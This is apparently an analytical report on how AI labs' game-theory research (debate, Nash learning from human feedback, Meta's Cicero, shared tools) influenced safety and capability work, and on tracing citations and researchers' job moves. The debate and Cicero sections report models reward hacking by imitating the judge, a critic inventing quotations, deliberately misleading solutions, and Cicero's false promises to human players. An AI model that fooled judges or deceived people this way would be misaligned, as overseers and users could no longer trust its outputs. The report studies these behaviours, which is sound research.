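Very successful ideas lose citations because everybody knows them. People now compute equilibria, for example, without citing John Nash's 1950 proof that they exist. Hindsight had the same problem. The engineers it studied depended on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had learned at university, but it counted neither as an event.

This makes tracing least reliable for the most influential results. A partial remedy is to search the full text of papers for the technique's name and draw a second sample from those that use the name without citing the seed. For self-play, the second sample might well be more informative. It would still miss people who use an idea under another name or who learned it from a colleague.

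#### Courtesy citations and false ones

Researchers sometimes cite a paper to please a likely reviewer, or because everyone else in the field cites it. The coders will usually mark such citations as background. These citations are harder to recognise when the authors say they "follow" a famous paper but take nothing from it. The coders then have to check the methods section for anything the authors borrowed.

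Invented references are a new and growing problem, but they are still rare. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) describes a Columbia University audit of 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from science, engineering and computing. The researchers' software flagged 1,135 references as fabricated, and experts confirmed about 86% of the 400 they reviewed. The rate rose from one paper in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. In computer science and AI, about 11 papers in 10,000 were affected over the whole period, so a sample of 200 would probably contain none. The same team found that language models invented 55% of the medical references they were asked for. An assessor who wants a model's help with the coding should therefore give it the papers to read, and never ask it to list from memory who used a result.

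#### Safety labels that follow fashion

Researchers describe the same work differently from year to year. When safety is popular with funders, a paper on getting agents to cooperate may open with a paragraph about catastrophic risk, and when investors are excited about agents, a very similar paper may open with one about better products. If the coders go by these descriptions, they will mistake a change in fashion for a change in how people use the result.

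The coders should decide what a paper is for from what its authors built and measured. Removing the title, introduction and year before the coders see the paper helps. They can then compare their answers with the authors' labels. In an invented example, authors call 5% of the citing papers safety research in 2019 and 30% in 2025, while the coders classify 8% and 12% that way. By the coders' count, the share of safety research grew by half, while the share labeled as safety research became six times as large.

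Coding by content is slower and depends on the coders' own ideas about which work reduces harm. A coder who thinks like Critch will mark many papers on multi-agent learning as capability research, while one who agrees with Dafoe and colleagues will mark more of them as safety. Two coders who share a view will get a high kappa, so the assessor should choose two who are known to disagree.

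## Which game-theory results reached alignment methods and model training

Researchers have built on four areas of the companies' game-theory research: debate between models, preference training framed as a search for an equilibrium, Meta's Cicero, and shared research tools. Reading the best-known follow-up papers, rather than classifying a random sample of citations, shows how people used a result but not how often.

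### Debate between models

RLHF works only if the people rating answers can tell good ones from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed a way to judge answers that people cannot check themselves. Two AI agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent won. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train the debaters by self-play.

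In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater raises only the point that most damages the other side's case. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true.

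#### What the theorems prove

Irving and colleagues also showed that a debate between perfect debaters would let a judge who can make only quick checks handle any question that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge looking at one proposed answer could handle only questions whose answers are quick to check.

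Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below 2^30, which is about a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

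But Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can count the primes himself. In general, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, then at Google DeepMind, removed this requirement for many problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, an honest debater needs little more computing than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the reasoning is, so a person could check a long legal contract by reading a few sentences of it. However, the model must be able to write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, have checked in full.

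Writing everything out takes a lot of work. Splitting a claim into smaller ones takes less, but a dishonest debater can split an easy question into very hard pieces. The opponent may know that one piece is false but be unable to tell which. Researchers saw this happen in experiments in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules to deal with this problem. Alice still splits her claim into pieces, but Bob now only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. Alice then picks a piece and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that any of his probabilities are wrong, and Bob wins.

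This makes it harder for honest debaters to win with arguments that small doubts can overturn. Suppose a correct argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and Bob gives each a 99% chance. The whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being right. The same doubts would hardly matter if the argument needed only 80 of the 100 steps. The guarantee for honest debaters therefore covers only arguments that still hold after small changes in the probabilities, and the judge will reject some correct arguments that don't. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and later became co-authors.

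Game theory accounts for only part of these results. The proofs rely heavily on complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. Game theory contributes the idea of designing a contest in which honesty is the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a kind of equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it.

#### What the experiments found

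The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge given only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

With text, the results depended on what the judge could see. In an experiment described in Quanta Magazine, models debated questions about a science fiction story. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after hearing debaters trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate. The debaters had read parts of the story, so they could give the judges new information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

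*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

Debate has also helped people judge claims more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one side did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and even after the debate it was not much better than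 chance, which is 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance.

These experiments tested debates between models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead used debate to train a Gemini model at Google DeepMind. One copy of the model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. For comparison, they also trained a model with the judge but no critic.

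Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, a behavior called reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one, and stayed high as training went on. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers.

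The critic also cheated. Before Kenton and colleagues limited how much it could write, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Against an even weaker judge, it made up quotations. The researchers think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

The benefits may not come from the process in the theorems, which often needs many rounds. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post on similar experiments with images, suggests that the opponent mostly makes reward hacking harder. If so, developers could get much of the benefit by adding a critic, and might have thought of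 that without the theorems.

The newest theory has done worst in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the game in which Bob estimates probabilities. The models exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative arguments instead of learning to be truthful. Guan and Hou say that model size does not fully explain these failures, but their models had only about a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much larger ones would behave.

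#### Whether anyone uses debate

Google DeepMind (2025) included debate in its plan for judging the answers of advanced AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, described how a company might use debate training to argue that an AI research agent would not sabotage its work. The argument depended on solving several open research problems.

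In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar say that DeepMind's team working on supervising stronger models puts most of its effort into experiments with debate, most of them unpublished at the time. Debate is not among the safety methods they describe as already used in Google's products, which include tools that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. In OpenAI's similar prover-verifier games, the model that writes solutions alternates between correct ones and wrong ones designed to fool the weaker checker, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*. As of 2026, no deployed system is publicly known to use either method.

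Debate was designed for safety, but it could also add a lot to capabilities. Developers can easily train models on mathematics because they can check the answers. If debate provided a reliable reward for open-ended research, which Kenton and colleagues list as a possible use, developers could also train models to be much better at such research.

### Training on preferences as a game

In RLHF, the model that predicts people's ratings usually scores each answer separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, showed how a single score can fail when people disagree.

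Suppose there are three possible answers and three equally large groups of users. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other comparisons and chooses at random. In each comparison, one group always picks the same answer and the other two split evenly, so the winner gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the choices:

| Comparison | Winner | Share of choices |
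|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | 67% |
| A or C | A | 67% |
| B or C | C | 67% |

No three scores can match these preferences, because B would have to score higher than A, A higher than C, and C higher than B.

If the first group shrinks to 30% of users and the others grow to 35% each, a model trained only to get the highest score will always answer A. If the first group instead grows to slightly more than a third, the model will always answer B, so a small change in who gives feedback can change the answer every user gets.

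Munos and colleagues propose looking for an equilibrium instead. They train a second model to compare two answers, and train the language model to write answers that people would prefer to any rival's at least half the time. With groups of 30%, 35% and 35%, the equilibrium is to answer A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. A slight change in the group sizes changes these percentages slightly.

To find the equilibrium, the language model writes one answer and a blend of its original and current versions writes another. The reward is the chance that people would prefer the first answer. The game is effectively zero-sum, so self-play suits it. Choosing randomly from a mixture of answers might suit requests for holiday ideas, but few people would want their medical advice chosen that way.

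*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with considering this idea first, which suggests that DeepMind's work was fairly replaceable. Many others have since built on the idea, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a general move from training against a fixed opponent to self-play. Keeping the training stable is a common problem. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a correction to stop simple self-play from becoming unstable, and *S-SPPO* (2026) deals with judges that are too confident when two answers mean nearly the same thing.

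#### How much the models improved

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested a practical method called Direct Nash Optimization on two small models. The test used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares two models' answers, and adjusted the results so that longer answers had no advantage. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The improved Llama model also scored higher than a version with nearly nine times as many parameters.

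But GPT-4o, which played the opponent, also wrote example answers for training, rated the models' answers and judged the final test. Judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. When Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with other models in training, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. The test is also easy to cheat. Other researchers scored 86.5% with a program that gave the same specially written reply to every question.

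It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from game theory. The practical method replaces the full calculation with ordinary training on pairs of good and bad answers, so it loses the theory's guarantees. Leaving out the stronger model's example answers was one of several changes that lowered the score by 6 to 10 percentage points. A similar Llama model trained with SimPO, which does not look for an equilibrium, scored 44.7% on the same benchmark, while *S-SPPO* reports 47.5%. The starting models and training data differed, so this is not a fair comparison, but it gives little reason to think that game theory made a large difference.

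#### Safety, capability or both

These are mainly capability gains. AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on MT-Bench, a similar test, mostly tracked general capability. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth.

The method could improve safety if it stopped a slight majority from deciding every answer, but win rates do not measure that. Munos and colleagues also hoped that training directly on preferences might reduce reward hacking. But in one experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to fool the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when the judge saw only one. Kenton and colleagues were not searching for an equilibrium, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit, but it is a reason to test for one.

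None of these papers identifies a released product that a company trained this way, although a company might not disclose it.

### Cicero

Cicero is easier to assess because it was a complete system that played against people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. Meta trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on messages from about 40,000 online games. A separate planning engine predicted what each of the other players would do, assuming they wanted to do well but would play roughly as people usually do. It then chose Cicero's moves and gave the language model a plan to base its messages on. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

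Self-play without that assumption about how people play had produced a program that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. But it did badly in games with several people, because its play did not match what potential allies expected.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game and second among the 19 with at least five. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

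#### Why safety researchers liked it

Some evidence supports the safety researchers who praised Cicero's steerability to Brown. Experts judged that 93% of its messages before filtering were consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that knew the state of the game but had no plan to follow.

Bakhtin and colleagues also wrote that this control made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the moves it planned for that turn, and they trained it to relate messages to moves using games in which players seemed to be telling the truth.

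#### The evidence that it deceived people

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024). They argued that Cicero made false promises, betrayed its allies and lied. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England it would defend England there.

Cicero's design makes such behaviour unsurprising. The planner could revise its plan after every message, so a promise that matched the plan when Cicero made it might no longer match by the end of the turn. Cicero's statements about later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from its planner. The filters also blocked messages that would help an opponent, such as a warning about an attack. Until the research was over, nobody told the players in those games that one of them was an AI, although the website did say that it had taken part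 in AI research.

The example shows that a system can be steerable without being honest to the people it deals with. The planner lets Cicero's operator compare the system's plan with its messages and see when it is misleading someone, but England's player could not make that comparison. Because deception is normal in Diplomacy, the example does not show that a similar system would lie in other settings.

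#### What happened to the design

Meta AI released Cicero's code and let researchers request the model, but no deployed system is publicly known to use its planner. Brown has also moved away from part of the approach. He told Latent Space that he used to think AI systems needed a separate way to model other players, but now thinks large enough models learn to do this by themselves.

Safety researchers now look for a system's intentions in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Shah and Farquhar describe monitoring this reasoning, which is useful because models need to write it out to solve hard problems. Monitoring it serves much the same purpose as reading Cicero's plans, but Shah and Farquhar do not trace the idea to Cicero, so it would be wrong to credit Meta's game theory with it.

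### OpenSpiel and Melting Pot

DeepMind's shared tools are the hardest to classify as helping safety or capabilities, because their effects depend on how others use them. One person could use OpenSpiel to build a better poker program, and another could use the same code to study how agents learn to collude.

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners and scores them on their own average reward. In some games, an agent can raise its score by taking advantage of strangers instead of cooperating with them. So although Melting Pot seems more clearly about safety, an assessor would have to check how the agents got their scores before counting a higher one as a safety gain.

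It is easier to estimate what would have happened without these tools. Most researchers would have written their own or used another library, so the tools mainly saved them time and made their results easier to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenSpiel saved a month of work on each of 100 projects, of which 20 were about safety, 30 about capabilities and 50 about neither. Safety research would have gained 20 months of work and capability research 30, but an assessor would still need to know what the researchers did with that time. Companies wouldn't normally build either tool into a product, so any effect on deployed systems would come through research that used it.

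| Strand | Safety use | Capability use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps weaker judges supervise stronger models and makes reward hacking harder | Could train models on tasks without checkable answers | Moderate: controlled experiments, with mixed results |
| Nash learning | Could stop small majorities from deciding every answer | Trains models to write answers that judges prefer | Moderate for capability, weak for safety |
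| Cicero | Lets operators see and control a system's plans; gives an early example of deception | Combines planning with negotiation | Strong for its results in one game, weak for its influence on later systems |
| OpenSpiel and Melting Pot | Help researchers study cooperation and collusion | Help researchers build and compare stronger agents | Weak: the effect depends on uses that nobody has fully counted |

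## Following where the researchers went

Published papers show how people built on debate, Cicero and the other game-theory research, but they reveal little about work that companies keep private. The researchers' later jobs can fill part of that gap, because people who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, which settings matter and which attractive ideas waste months.

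Researchers' careers become more useful as evidence when companies publish less. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Fortune, 2026).

### Knowledge that people cannot get from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins interviewed researchers at seven British laboratories and five in North America. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none that Collins interviewed had succeeded. The laboratories that got one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between the two. Long-term moves accounted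 for four of the 12 main links through which the knowledge spread.

Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve it thought it needed. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with aluminium banister rail. A researcher at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

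AI research differs partly from laser building, because anyone can download code such as OpenSpiel. But companies keep the code for training their best models secret and don't normally let rivals visit to see it. A larger share of the knowledge that passes between them therefore probably moves through hiring than it did among the laser builders. Anthropic, for example, had its own RLHF system early on, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

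### How much knowledge follows a recruit

In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2010), Singh and Agrawal measured how much companies use the earlier inventions of people they hire. They took 3,976 patents by inventors who later changed companies and paired each with a similar patent by an inventor who stayed. They then counted how often the hiring company cited each patent before and after the move.

They needed the earlier counts because companies tend to recruit people whose ideas already interest them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company cites two groups of patents this many times a year:

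| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 3 | 8 | +5 |
| Similar patents by people who stayed put | 2 | 4 | +2 |

After the move, the recruits' patents get four more citations than the others. They were already getting one more before the move, so at most three of the four extra citations are due to it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

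Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor roughly tripled the company's use of that person's earlier patents, from a low base of about 14 citations a year for every 1,000 patents to about 40. The increase was 202%, or 219% in the version published in 2011. The recruits themselves accounted for almost half of the increase, and their share stayed high for years. Inventors who had not worked with them accounted for only about a third. A company that hires a game theorist may therefore benefit from that person's knowledge of game theory without many colleagues learning it.

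*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) followed 9,483 leading life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved to a distant institution. By the end of the study, researchers near the new institution had cited the movers' old articles more than twice as often as researchers in a randomly chosen place had cited similar articles by scientists who stayed. However, citations near the new institution were already higher before the move and began rising two years before it.

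Researchers near the old institution kept citing the movers' articles about as often as before, so they did not forget what they had learned. But inventors there cited the movers' patents less, which suggests that inventors depend more on having the person nearby. Azoulay and colleagues left out scientists who moved into industry, so their results may not apply to people who leave a university for an AI company.

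The benefit of hiring AI workers seems to depend on where they worked before. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) covers moves among more than 16,000 US companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive by hiring AI workers from companies that had invested in AI, and the effect was two to three times as large as the equivalent effect for traditional information technology. The gains came from hiring from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation, while hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Higher productivity is closer to a capability gain than to a safety gain, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of safety skills.

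### Recent moves between AI companies

AI workers who change jobs increasingly go to a small share of companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that attracted the most AI workers received 55.8% of these moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The study identified AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions, so it includes many jobs that have little to do with the most advanced models.

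Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, has more recent figures for 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 AI companies. Nolan reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about 12 in 2023.

Anthropic was already attracting people from its rivals in 2025. The investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one.

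None of these figures separates safety roles from capability roles. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, so counting every move there as a move into safety would be badly misleading.

### A procedure for coding careers

1. Take the names from a dated document, such as a paper's author list, so that nobody can add or drop people after seeing what they did next.
2. Decide in advance when to check on them, for example every six months for five years.
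3. For each date, record the person's employer, team and role, using only what the person or the employer has made public.
4. Have two people separately code each role as safety, capability, mixed, neither or unknown.
5. Do the same for similar researchers from another field.
6. Compare how much the two groups have changed since the starting date.

The checks need to be frequent because researchers can change employers within months. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* describes a return to OpenAI so short that a yearly check could have missed it.

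Recording each researcher's team matters because people with the same employer can do very different work. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) leaves Meta's AI researchers out of its figures for leading AI laboratories because LinkedIn does not list Meta AI separately from the rest of Meta.

People can also change roles without changing employer. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and Nolan reports that 13 have since left. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind had also reassigned most of the 29 within about a year, some to its Gemini language models and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Someone who recorded only employers would have missed these reassignments.

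### Comparing them with other researchers

Suppose that 60% of the people from a game-theory team end up in capability roles, compared with 70% of all laboratory researchers. The 60% is then no sign that game theory pushes people into capability research.

The assessor should also look at where both groups started. These numbers are invented too:

| | In capability roles at the start | Four years later | Change |
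|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Other researchers | 60% | 70% | +10 points |

The game theorists are still less likely than their colleagues to be in capability roles, but they have moved towards those roles much faster. The final percentages alone would not show this.

Small groups make such comparisons unreliable. For a group of 26 people, the usual 95% margin of error around 60% is about 19 percentage points. Measuring the difference between 60% and 70% to within 10 points would take about 173 people in each group. The margin matters for claiming that game theory tends to lead people in one direction, though not for describing what those 26 people did.

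The best comparison group would come from the same company and year and have similar seniority. Cicero, for example, could be compared with a 2022 Meta paper on language models. AlphaFold2 is a poor match for DeepMind's game theory papers because it won a Nobel Prize and gave its authors unusual opportunities. Still, 45% of them have left, so departures from a well-known DeepMind team are not surprising in themselves.

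### Three lists of authors

The author lists of three game-theory papers provide a set of researchers to follow. The Cicero paper by Bakhtin and colleagues has 26 authors, the DeepMind team's summary by Gemp and colleagues has 27, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, from 2020, has eight. Yoram Bachrach, Edward Hughes, Kate Larson and Kevin McKee are on both of the last two lists, so there are 57 different people.

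The table gives the later roles established so far:

| List | Authors | Capability | Safety or governance | Not yet searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, 2022 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 24 (92%) |
| DeepMind team's summary, 2022 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 (100%) |
| *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 (88%) |

"Not yet searched" is different from "unknown", which means a coder looked for somebody's role and could not find it. Many of the people not yet searched probably have public pages that show their roles. Until somebody checks, the share of Cicero authors who went into capability roles could be anything from 8% to 100%, and the DeepMind list provides no evidence either way.

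The 2022 summary allows a partial earlier check on the 2020 list. It names the four shared authors as members of DeepMind's game-theory team, so half of the eight were doing multi-agent research there two years later, whether or not they had been in 2020.

The Cicero list also needs careful reading because its authors had different jobs. Seven listed both Meta and a university as affiliations, so for some of them a later university post may be a return rather than a change of direction. The paper marks 14 of the 26 authors as equal contributors. An assessor could report those 14 separately, since they probably learned more from the project than those with smaller roles.

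#### Anton Bakhtin

According to IQ.wiki, Bakhtin worked at Meta from 2017 to 2023 and then joined Anthropic, where he helped develop the Claude 3 models. heise online's *Meta on a shopping spree* reported in 2025 that he was returning to Meta. IQ.wiki is a weak source because it describes him, in the same paragraph, as being at Anthropic and as having recently joined Meta's superintelligence team. A careful coder would look for confirmation from Bakhtin or Meta before recording his current role.

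Bakhtin's role may have changed much less than his employer did. Because Anthropic calls itself a safety company, he seems to have moved into safety and out again if judged by employer alone, but developing Claude 3 was mainly capability work. When Claude 3 came out, he commented that "RL [reinforcement learning] never works, until it does". Cicero's planner also used reinforcement learning, so he probably brought some of his skills with him.

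#### Noam Brown

Brown left Meta for OpenAI, where he helped develop its reasoning models. In late 2024 his website listed his subjects there as multi-step reasoning, self-play and multi-agent AI. This list is much better evidence of continuity with his earlier work on games than a job title such as "research scientist", because two of the three subjects come directly from that work.

#### Allan Dafoe

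Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford when *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appeared, and later moved to Google DeepMind to work on safety and governance. His move counts as a safety outcome for one researcher on the list, but he was already working on AI governance before the paper, so it would be wrong to credit research on cooperation with leading him into the field.

### Where the method goes wrong

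#### People who would have moved anyway

The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Meta as the second most common source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bakhtin and Brown therefore made common career moves, and might have made them even if they had worked on something else at Meta. A comparison group can show how common such a move is, but not what one particular person would have done.

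If the researcher hadn't moved, the new employer would usually have hired someone else for the job. If that person would have been almost as good, the move changed little at that company, however important the job was. The researcher's absence from the old job may matter more.

#### Safety teams at companies that build frontier models

A safety researcher at such a company may prevent accidents and also help it release more powerful products sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how the company decides when to release a product, as in Critch and Christiano's disagreement about reliability. The job is a safety role either way, so an assessor has to find out how the company makes that decision before counting the job as a contribution to safety.

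#### Roles that mix both

Many people train models to be both more useful and less harmful. Whoever classifies the roles can mark these as mixed, but should show how much the result depends on them. Suppose that of 20 people, six have safety roles, eight have capability roles and six have mixed ones. The share working on capabilities is 40% if mixed roles aren't counted as capability work and 70% if they are. Knowing what those six people spend most of their time on would narrow the range, but companies rarely publish that.

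#### Fame

Well-known people are easier to trace. The Next Web reports that an anonymous account on X revealed Metz's move before any newsroom did, and that hobbyists now watch researchers' profiles for such changes. Few people are likely to watch the profile of a junior engineer.

Studies of influential people have the same problem. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats moves between organisations as a way for knowledge to spread, but its network covers about 60 named people, chosen for their leadership roles, and about 40 organisations. Zeki's figures have nearly the opposite gap. They leave out managers and executives, so a researcher promoted to run a team could drop out of the data.

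Fame can distort a count, as this example with invented numbers shows. Six of a paper's 26 authors are famous, and five of those six go into capability roles. Eight of the other 20 do too, so the true share is 13 out of 26, or 50%. If coders find all six famous authors but only five of the others, two of them in capability roles, they will report seven out of 11, or 64%. Searching for each person for the same amount of time would reduce the distortion, but famous people would still be easier to find.

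Companies may also prefer to hire researchers who are already successful. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) examined 60,701 AI researchers, of whom about 8% moved from universities to industry. Those who moved had the highest publication totals and average citations. Hired researchers' papers may therefore look influential because companies choose influential people, even if hiring them does nothing to spread the papers' ideas.

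#### Skills learned somewhere else

Brown learned to build poker programs at Carnegie Mellon, so much of the expertise he took to OpenAI predated his time at Meta. Bakhtin had been a software engineer at Yandex and Google before joining Meta. Cicero's authors also needed skill with language models, which every AI company wanted by 2023. If one of them later trained chatbots, the new employer may have hired them for that skill and had no interest in Diplomacy.

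An assessor can compare a researcher's work before, during and after a project to judge which skills came from it. Someone who had trained language models for years before Cicero and did so again afterwards probably owes little of that skill to game theory. Someone who first learned to combine language models with planning on Cicero, and then built similar systems elsewhere, is a much better example of skills carrying over from the project.

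#### Friends who move together

Colleagues often follow one another, so several moves may have a single cause. Five members of the founding group of Thinking Machines, the startup led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, have gone to Meta, three have returned to OpenAI and one has joined xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). These nine people probably did not each judge independently which company does the most interesting research. If four Cicero authors joined a laboratory because the first of them recommended it, an assessor should not count their moves as four separate signs that game theory leads people there.

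### What a move can show about skill, and about earlier papers

A job move is good evidence that skill was transferred if the person had the skill before moving, the new employer lacked it, and colleagues there began using it afterwards. A job title cannot establish any of these. Hunter Lightman's account of Brown pressing OpenAI colleagues to let models think for longer is better evidence, because it describes what Brown did after he arrived. But OpenAI was already working on reinforcement learning, so it already had part of the skill.

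Geoffrey Irving, who is not on any of the three lists, is an example from the safety side. He helped invent debate at OpenAI and later worked on it at Google DeepMind. Researchers there could have learned about debate from the original paper, but since he worked on the same unusual idea at both companies, he probably brought some knowledge of it with him.

Where researchers went next doesn't show how valuable their earlier papers were. A project can teach people to run large experiments even if the resulting paper is useless, and a very good paper can help thousands of people who never meet its authors. Companies may also hire people because a difficult project proved their talent, even if its results are of no use to the company. If every Cicero author had gone into capability research, that would not make the Cicero paper as large a contribution to capabilities as their later work.

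An assessor who finds that a researcher's move mattered should avoid counting its effect twice. For example, an estimate of how much sooner poker research brought reasoning models already includes Brown's influence on them.
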